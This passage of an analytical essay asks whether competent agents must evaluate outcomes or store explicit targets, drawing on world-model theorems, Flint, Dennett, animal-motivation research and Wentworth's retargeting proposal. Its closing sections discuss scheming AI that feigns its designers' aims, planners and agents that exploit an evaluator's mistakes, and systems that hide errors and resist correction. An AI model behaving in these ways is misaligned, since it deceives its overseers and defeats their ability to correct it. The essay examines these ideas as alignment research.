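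Even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities, since an agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore also offers the agent lotteries with known chances of winning. If the bet's chance is 0.6, the agent should prefer it to a lottery with a chance of 0.55 but not to one with a chance of 0.65. If the bet's chance is 0.9, the agent should prefer it to both lotteries. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.05.

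Nayebi's theorem about memory concerns the agent's internals more directly. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the next event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent that can't tell the histories apart wins half its bets on average instead of 80%, a regret of 37.5%. An agent with low regret must therefore have an internal state that differs between the two histories. The same reasoning applies to the cloned robot policies that failed for lack of memory.

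Nayebi also considers agents that face several regimes, each of which calls for different bets. Such agents need an internal state that tracks the regime, and Nayebi compares this state to emotions or bodily needs that influence many decisions at once. The theorem only requires the agent to distinguish the regimes, so it doesn't show that competence requires evaluation. For example, an action table with separate entries for "hungry" and "full" distinguishes them without ranking any outcomes.

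### From a recoverable model to outcome evaluation

Even so, these theorems arguably imply that the agent evaluates outcomes. To do well, it has to choose the alternative more likely to succeed, and that seems to require comparing the alternatives' chances.

However, the comparison may have taken place before the agent acts. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With ten trials for each, k can range from 0 to 9, giving 20,000 choices between A and B. Someone could calculate the right answers and store them in a table of 20,000 bits. An agent could look up its first action in this table and then move at random, as in Cifuentes's proof. It would make all 20,000 choices correctly, and an outsider could recover every probability to within about 0.1.

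The theorem holds for this agent because its table contains enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities. But the agent never predicts a result or compares chances of success. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model.

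A table covering every possible goal would be enormous. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. With only two alternatives and a depth of 11, this small environment has more than 10⁶⁶⁰ goals. Nobody could store such a table, but Richens and colleagues place no limit on the size of the agent, so an agent that used one would satisfy their premises.

The agent also receives its goal as an input. The maintenance robot may have to compare its chances of repairing the machine with its chances of finding an engineer, but the person who instructed it decided that either result was worth achieving. A sufficiently general robot would break the machine just as well if told to. The recovered model contains transitions but no utilities, so it provides no ranking of outcomes.

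An agent can also evaluate outcomes without predicting them. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares predicting what each option would lead to with scoring each option directly. Direct scores work like cached values. A prediction adds no evidence because it is calculated from information the agent already has, so choices based on the best direct scores are at least as good as those based on predictions. The proof holds the agent's information fixed but not the size of its network, so direct scoring might need more memory.

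### Behaving as if maximizing utility

An older group of theorems seems to concern evaluation directly. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe it as maximizing expected utility. This means there are utilities and beliefs such that the agent always prefers the action with the highest average utility under those beliefs.

Richens and colleagues object that such a description may fit even an agent that acts at random. If every outcome has the same utility, a random choice is as good as any other. The description is then correct, but it gives no reason to think that the agent contains utilities or knows anything about the world.

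The axioms exclude some behavior, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. They also require a full preference ordering, which a policy doesn't provide. According to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms. But an action table that copied a perfect utility maximizer would fit the description of one without containing any utilities.

Describing an agent as maximizing utility is also easy to revise after the fact. An extensively trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants doesn't seem to be maximizing the value of food, but we can still call it a utility maximizer if we assign utility to pressing the lever. If the rat later stops, we can say that it now prefers to rest. A utility function that we adjust after every experiment doesn't predict what the rat will do in the next one, whereas a value stored inside the rat would.

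In another form of Ruffini's theorem, a regulator behaves as if it were trying to give the world's output the shortest possible description. This describes the effect of the regulator's actions, and the regulator need not calculate the length of any description.

### What would make evaluation necessary

A limit on memory is the most obvious premise to add, since it rules out the enormous table. In Cifuentes's choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, with r and s up to 100, a table needs 10,000 answers for each transition. If a push works with a probability of 0.3, a short rule gives the same answers: choose the successes whenever r is no more than 0.296 × s, where 0.296 is the logarithm of 0.7 divided by the logarithm of 0.3.

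This rule ranks the two actions by their results without calculating a chance of success, because the smaller of r and 0.296 × s always belongs to the action that is more likely to succeed. Here, the limit on memory favors a very simple form of evaluation.

A memory limit doesn't force an agent to evaluate outcomes on every task, since the wall-follower's fixed rule also needs almost no memory. On tasks with no compact policy, the limit makes competence impossible. An argument from memory limits therefore also needs a range of goals that no fixed rule can satisfy.

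One way to get such a range is to let the value of results change after training. In these theorems, a goal is either achieved or not. Suppose instead that an agent knows how to reach two places, and that before each run someone assigns each place a payoff from 1 to 1,000, which allows a million possible pairs. To keep its regret low across all of them, the agent must go to the place with the higher payoff whenever the difference is large.

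An agent could choose between the two places by using a table with a million entries, but an agent with room for only a few hundred bits has to calculate its choice from the two payoffs. The calculation must favor whichever place has a clearly higher payoff. This amounts to ranking the two results and acting on the ranking, so outcome evaluation seems necessary in this case.

This argument is only a sketch. A proof would need to define what it means for a circuit to compare two quantities. Altair left a similar problem open by not defining the "degree of agent structure". The argument also doesn't show that the agent has to search or predict, since it could have memorized the routes to both places.

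The new premise is demanding, and many competent systems never have to satisfy it. A young starling doesn't have to adjust its heading to payoffs that change from one autumn to the next. A robot trained to fold shirts can work for years in a laundry where the goal is always a folded shirt. An agent that shops for many customers comes closer to satisfying the premise, because each customer may weigh price, quality and speed in a combination that never appeared in the agent's training.

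## Whether the target must be represented inside the agent

A shopping agent with many customers needs some record of what each one wants. One might argue that every competent agent likewise contains a representation of the result it reaches, since it reaches the same result from many starting points and gets back on course when disturbed, and something must fix which result that is.

An agent can reach a target without representing it, because whatever fixes the result may lie outside the agent or be spread across many separate parts of it. A ball released anywhere in a valley comes to rest at the bottom because of the valley's shape. A young starling's heading leads to a place where it can survive the winter because birds with worse headings died. Simulated wasps built combs by following a list of separate responses, none of which described a comb. The desert ant does carry a record of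 where its nest is, but researchers had to displace the ant to learn this.

### Two ways to reach a corner

Suppose a floor of 10 × 10 squares has an exit in the top right corner. One agent stores an arrow for each of the other 99 squares. The 90 arrows in the first nine columns point right, and the nine in the last column point up. A second agent stores the exit's position, column 10 and row 10. It moves sideways until its column matches, then up or down until its row matches. Both agents take the same path from every square and still reach the exit if someone moves them to another square.

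If the exit moves to the top left corner, someone only has to change the column from 10 to 1 in the agent with the stored position. To make the agent with the arrows take the shortest route, someone has to change or remove all 90 arrows that point right.

People may mean any of the following when they say that an agent has a target:

| Sense of "target" | Example | How to send the system elsewhere |
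|---|---|---|
| Explicit stored target | The position of the exit | Write in another position |
| Variable that redirects behavior | The length of a governor's linkage | Adjust it and see what speed results |
| Target implicit in dispositions | The 99 arrows | Rewrite most of the arrows |
| Target ascribed by an observer | "The ball is trying to reach the bottom" | Reshape the valley |

The argument requires an explicit stored target, or at least a variable that serves the same function. But a variable can redirect behavior without representing a destination. For example, changing "on top of" to "under" makes the brick-laying builder's staircase descend, but neither phrase specifies where the staircase should end.

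### Defining a system by where it ends up

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without mentioning representations. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes whatever does the work and whatever it works on, such as builders and their materials. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

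One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), which takes it a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². From a guess of 1 it moves to 1.004, and eventually it reaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 along the way, the next guess is 2.916 and the program still ends at 1.414. (Overwriting it with −1 would lead to the negative root, so the basin is smaller than Flint suggests.) The program stores in advance a condition that the answer must satisfy, not the answer itself, and changing the 2 in that condition to a 3 would make it converge on 1.732.

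Flint treats retargetability, the ease of changing a system's target, as a separate property. In a robot that moves a vase, changing a few memory registers sends the vase to a different place. No such tiny change will make a ball roll anywhere but to the bottom of its valley. A tree falls in between. It grows toward its full size even after someone cuts it off at the trunk, but giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells. It also has no separate part that does the optimizing. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, so if the genes represent the full-grown tree, they don't do it by storing a plan of where each branch will be.

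The same result can also have more than one cause. Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. On a clear slope, gravity would take the ball there anyway. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball gets to the bottom only because the robot lifts it over. An observer who never saw a barrier couldn't tell whether the robot's goal made any difference.

*Defining optimization* raises the problem that anything a system ends up doing could be called its target. Flint's definition largely avoids this, because an observer has to name the target configurations and then check whether the system still reaches them after a disturbance. The definition therefore gives a clear meaning to the claim that something fixes the result, but it leaves open whether that something is a representation.

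### Goals as a way of predicting behavior

Daniel Dennett held that if treating a system as having a goal reliably predicts its behavior, there is no further question about whether it really has one. In his "intentional stance", an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, someone can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, even though its calculations are nothing like human thought. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human society from physics alone, without crediting people with beliefs or desires. He argued that the patterns we describe in those terms are still objective, because such a simple description predicts so much.

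The description "It heads for the top right corner" predicts the moves of both grid agents from all 99 squares, so the stance works equally well for either. But an engineer can't learn from it whether redirecting the agent will take one change or 90, though that is an objective fact too. It also doesn't predict what happens if someone adds five columns on the right and puts each agent in column 12. The agent with the stored position goes left to column 10, while the other has no arrow to follow.

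Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They first object to a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which compares an agent's behavior with what an agent pursuing a given goal would do. If a mouse's maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish looking for cheese from wandering at random. The same is true if the cheese becomes a black hole that pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases are fairly easy to fix. For example, a later method first estimates what an agent is capable of and then measures how fully it uses that capability.

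An agent's goal can be hard to specify from its behavior. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it would run the same way in each case. Replacing the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand would rule out some descriptions of the goal, but there are always finer ones to test.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese itself. The example is a good reason to be careful about what a target representation stands for, but it doesn't show that the mouse lacks one. If someone put a yellow block in the maze, the mouse would go to the block. The mouse has an internal target, and the environment determines whether reaching it leads to cheese.

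To test whether goals can be read from a network's internals, one study trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. It then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, and the program did no better than chance. The study concludes that the same goal can take so many internal forms that most goals become indistinguishable.

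That conclusion is too strong. The units in a ten-unit hidden layer can be put in 3,628,800 different orders without changing what the network does, so similar networks can have very different lists of weights. A classifier also doesn't steer toward anything over time. The experiment shows that a goal can be hard to recognize by comparing the raw weights of many networks. It doesn't rule out finding a target in a particular system by observing its activity and interfering with it, as researchers did with the fruit fly's FC2 cells.

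Rajcic and Søgaard's most interesting biological example comes from Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode how far they have progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal by tracking its progress, without representing the goal itself. This would be another way for reaching a goal to depend on the structure of a task the animal has learned.

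### What a represented goal makes possible

The case for represented goals is stronger when an agent has to combine them. Abel and Ho regard goals as representations that an agent can combine with one another and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to finish a marathon and also avoid injury will still train, but will increase the distance gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching prevents injuries, the goal of avoiding injury will lead them to stretch as well.

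Stored behaviors don't combine in this way. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows how to collect a large cheese along with either a small blue one or a small pink one. Suppose the rat starts at (0, 0), with the large cheese at (0, 10), the blue one at (−3, 5) and the pink one at (3, 5). Each learned route detours to one side. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight up the middle, where it misses both small cheeses. If it combines the goals and then plans, it can go to the blue cheese, across to the pink one and on to the large one, a walk of about 17.7 units.

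An agent that only repeats one task never has to represent its goal. Even when an agent does represent its goal, its behavior may not reveal how. Abel and Ho point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" can lead to much the same behavior, although the second is easier to plan from.

### Drives, preferences and goals in animals

If represented goals are mainly useful for flexibility, many animals may not need them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple drives, such as thirst, are often enough. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) sets out this argument and then disputes it.

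Sterelny begins with responses to a single cue. A cockroach runs from a gust of air because the gust may come from an attacker. Such responses take little processing, but other animals can exploit them, as predators do when they imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. An animal that faces misleading signals does better to combine several cues into something like a belief. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the warblers judge an egg by its size, color and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby.

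Sterelny thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to motivation, because the parts of one body don't benefit from deceiving one another. Selection should make signals such as thirst reliable, and a fixed order of priority can settle conflicts between drives. An animal then drinks when it is short of water, without representing a drink as its goal.

*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives an example of such an ordering. Some sea slugs eat almost anything, including their own eggs, but while laying them they release a hormone that stops them from eating. The slug protects its eggs without representing them as valuable.

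Spurrett doubts that such arrangements are enough for most animals. The body's signals are less clear than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for digestible sugars, and the brain has to combine readings from temperature receptors that are very unevenly distributed. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the cheeks have about four. Fixed priorities also waste opportunities. An animal that always puts thirst before hunger would choose a pool with a liter of water and no food over one with 0.95 liters and plenty of food. An animal that valued both water and food would choose the second pool.

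Spurrett concludes that animals benefit from states that represent the values of actions or outcomes. Spurrett calls these states preferences, and they need not represent goals. In experiments on eye movements, activity in the neurons that drive each movement reflected its expected reward. A value attached to a movement can rank it against other movements without specifying what it leads to, like the cached value for "left" at the fork. Spurrett therefore gives a reason for animals to evaluate outcomes, but only indirectly a reason for them to represent targets. Sterelny counts only states that represent goals as preferences, and thinks humans have them to some extent but few other species do.

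In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett adds that information about the world is useless to an animal unless something sets priorities among its possible actions. That seems right, but a fixed order of drives would also set priorities, though crudely.

Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, gives a more direct reason to represent goals. An animal with a represented goal can compute its response to a situation, so it doesn't need a table of responses. Computing takes more time and attention, but Schulz expects it to be advantageous when the right response depends on many cues, is easy to work out, and changes often.

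Schulz's example is an ape choosing which coalition to join. The invitation may be a gesture or a glance, from five high-ranking apes or seven lower-ranking ones, and the group's membership keeps changing. A lookup table would need an entry for every combination, yet the ape can choose well using the size of the coalition and its own rank. Schulz accepts that an animal could imitate most such decisions if it had enough reflexes or acquired new ones quickly. On this account, representing a goal makes an animal more efficient but isn't strictly required for competence.

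### When a separate target is worth its cost

On the 10 × 10 floor, if the exit can be on any of the 100 squares, an agent that stores arrows needs 99 for each exit, or 9,900 in total. The other agent needs one rule and two numbers. If someone then builds a wall, the first agent may need corrections in all 100 sets of arrows. An agent that plans with a map only has to add the wall once and can use the corrected map for every exit.

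With one permanent exit, the 99 arrows work better because they take little memory and following one is faster than planning a route. A separate target is therefore most useful when goals change often and the same knowledge helps with many of them. The goal-conditioned agents in the theorems about world models are an extreme case, since they have to handle an enormous number of goals that someone else chooses.

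Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against separate targets in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They quote Beren Millidge's point that an agent able to pursue any goal must keep information irrelevant to its current one and give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained parts. They therefore don't expect ordinary training to produce a "goal slot", a place in the network that holds a replaceable goal. Their argument is convincing for a network with one narrow task, but weaker for an assistant that receives a new task with every instruction. Such an assistant needs some representation of the current instruction, although its more general tendencies may still be spread across many responses.

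### Finding a target and replacing it

If a trained AI system has a separate target, engineers might be able to change it directly, as John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). They would find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, then find its internal search process and connect it to that concept. This would remove the problem of a system acquiring a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, but the designers would still have to choose a good goal.

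The proposal assumes that the system has a usable version of the right concept and a search process that can take different targets. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption, because the concepts that matter to people may exist in the system only in fuzzy form.

Commenters on Wentworth's essay objected to the second assumption. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then its behavior depends mostly on how it generated them. If all ten suit the old goal, a new target only makes the system choose the one that serves the new target least badly.

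The commenter who made this point added that the rules of thumb that speed up a search usually work for only one goal, so engineers would have to change them too. Wentworth replied that many of these rules suit an environment rather than a goal. In a maze, for example, the walk to any destination is at least as long as the straight-line distance. But that distance is a poor guide in a maze with many turns, where a rule learned for one exit could work far better.

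Another commenter gave Stockfish as an example of a system whose shortcuts suit only one goal. Its rules for judging which side is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible. How much worse a system performs when someone changes its target depends on how much it relies on shortcuts that suit only the old one.

Wentworth also argued that people must have some search process that works for many tasks, because they take on new targets all the time. A colleague had been asked at various times to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and settle neighbors' complaints about a party. Wentworth conceded that most people mostly act on cached responses, and that someone with a single fixed search target would behave very differently from an ordinary person. The example shows that people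 can adopt a goal when asked, but not that altering one state in the brain would replace the goals they already have.

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect a small agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simple open-ended environment. It concludes that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which the researchers could at least partly redirect, but no redirectable long-horizon reasoning toward a goal. Editing the cheese channels in the maze network also gave researchers only partial control. Finding a target that influences behavior is therefore not enough for Wentworth's proposal, because there may be no general search that uses that target.

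The format of an agent's goal also limits which goals can replace it. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and its designer wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Rewards for individual turns can't express this. For left-right to beat left-left, a right turn in the second room must earn more than a left turn, but for right-left to beat right-right, it must earn less. Abel and Ho cite a general proof that rewards based only on the present state can't express some sets of acceptable policies. The agent could satisfy this designer only if its state included a memory of the first turn or its goals had a richer format.

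### An internal score that is not the target

Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is 1, the classifier has no influence. With a moderate N, the result depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. With a huge N, the planner finds plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

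Belrose and Pope conclude that more search doesn't make the planner scheme to avoid lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the hospital to prevent surgery. Their example illustrates well how evaluation differs from having a target, because the planner ranks plans by an estimated result, yet describing it as trying to avoid lawsuits would predict its behavior badly. However, the conclusion depends on the classifier being unreliable outside the cases it learned from. The searcher at the fork has an accurate score for every box, so the highest score and the target coincide.

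Alex Turner draws a different lesson from the same weakness. An agent whose purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly will look for the evaluator's mistakes, because a plan that exploits a mistake gets a high rating. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and who therefore has a reason to deceive her.

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner proposes that values can guide an agent's search by influencing which plans it considers next, without being what it maximizes. An agent that values learning would then avoid thoughts likely to distort its judgment of what it is learning, since those would lead to less learning.

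This proposal is about the form that evaluation takes. The child who wants to work hard may foresee that talking about a video game will distract him in class, and walk away from his friends. He has predicted a result and acted on his judgment of it, without scoring every plan. Turner therefore assumes that several values, each active in some situations, can produce competent planning. The objection about how a system comes up with its plans applies here too. If something selects strongly among plans before the agent considers them, mistakes in that selection can do the same damage as mistakes in a final score.

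### Dangerous behavior without a goal slot

Belrose and Pope's essay mainly criticizes an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its designers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal because it would behave well for strategic reasons. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

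Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, even though the rules that fit those examples but get most other sums wrong vastly outnumber the rules that get them right. So we can't infer what training will produce by counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely.

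One could still assign equal odds to possible goals, but not to possible behaviors, on the grounds that goals explain behavior. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed assigning equal odds only to explanatory variables. Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't explain behavior. On their view, a trained system has many responses that different situations activate, and describing its goal only summarizes those responses. They compare this to a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly every small black dot around the frog is a fly, so they think there is no precise fact about whether it aims at flies or at dots. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of reasoning from equal odds.

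Some replies to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that scheming doesn't require a "goal slot", a single place where a goal is stored. They pointed out that job applicants and politicians misrepresent their motives, though the human brain may have no such place. A defender of the essay objected that people can already reason about consequences, whereas the dispute is about whether AI systems will develop that ability. The response was that developers may train systems directly on tasks that reward such reasoning.

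Belrose and Pope's criticism works against counting the possible contents of a slot, since there is nothing to count if no slot exists. It is less reassuring about behavior, because a system whose separate responses led it to hide its mistakes in one situation and resist correction in another could do harm without representing an overall aim. Such a system would also be harder to repair by Wentworth's method, because engineers would have to change many responses, like the 90 arrows. But these responses may stop working together in unfamiliar situations, whereas a system with a stored target and an accurate map could keep finding new ways to reach the target.
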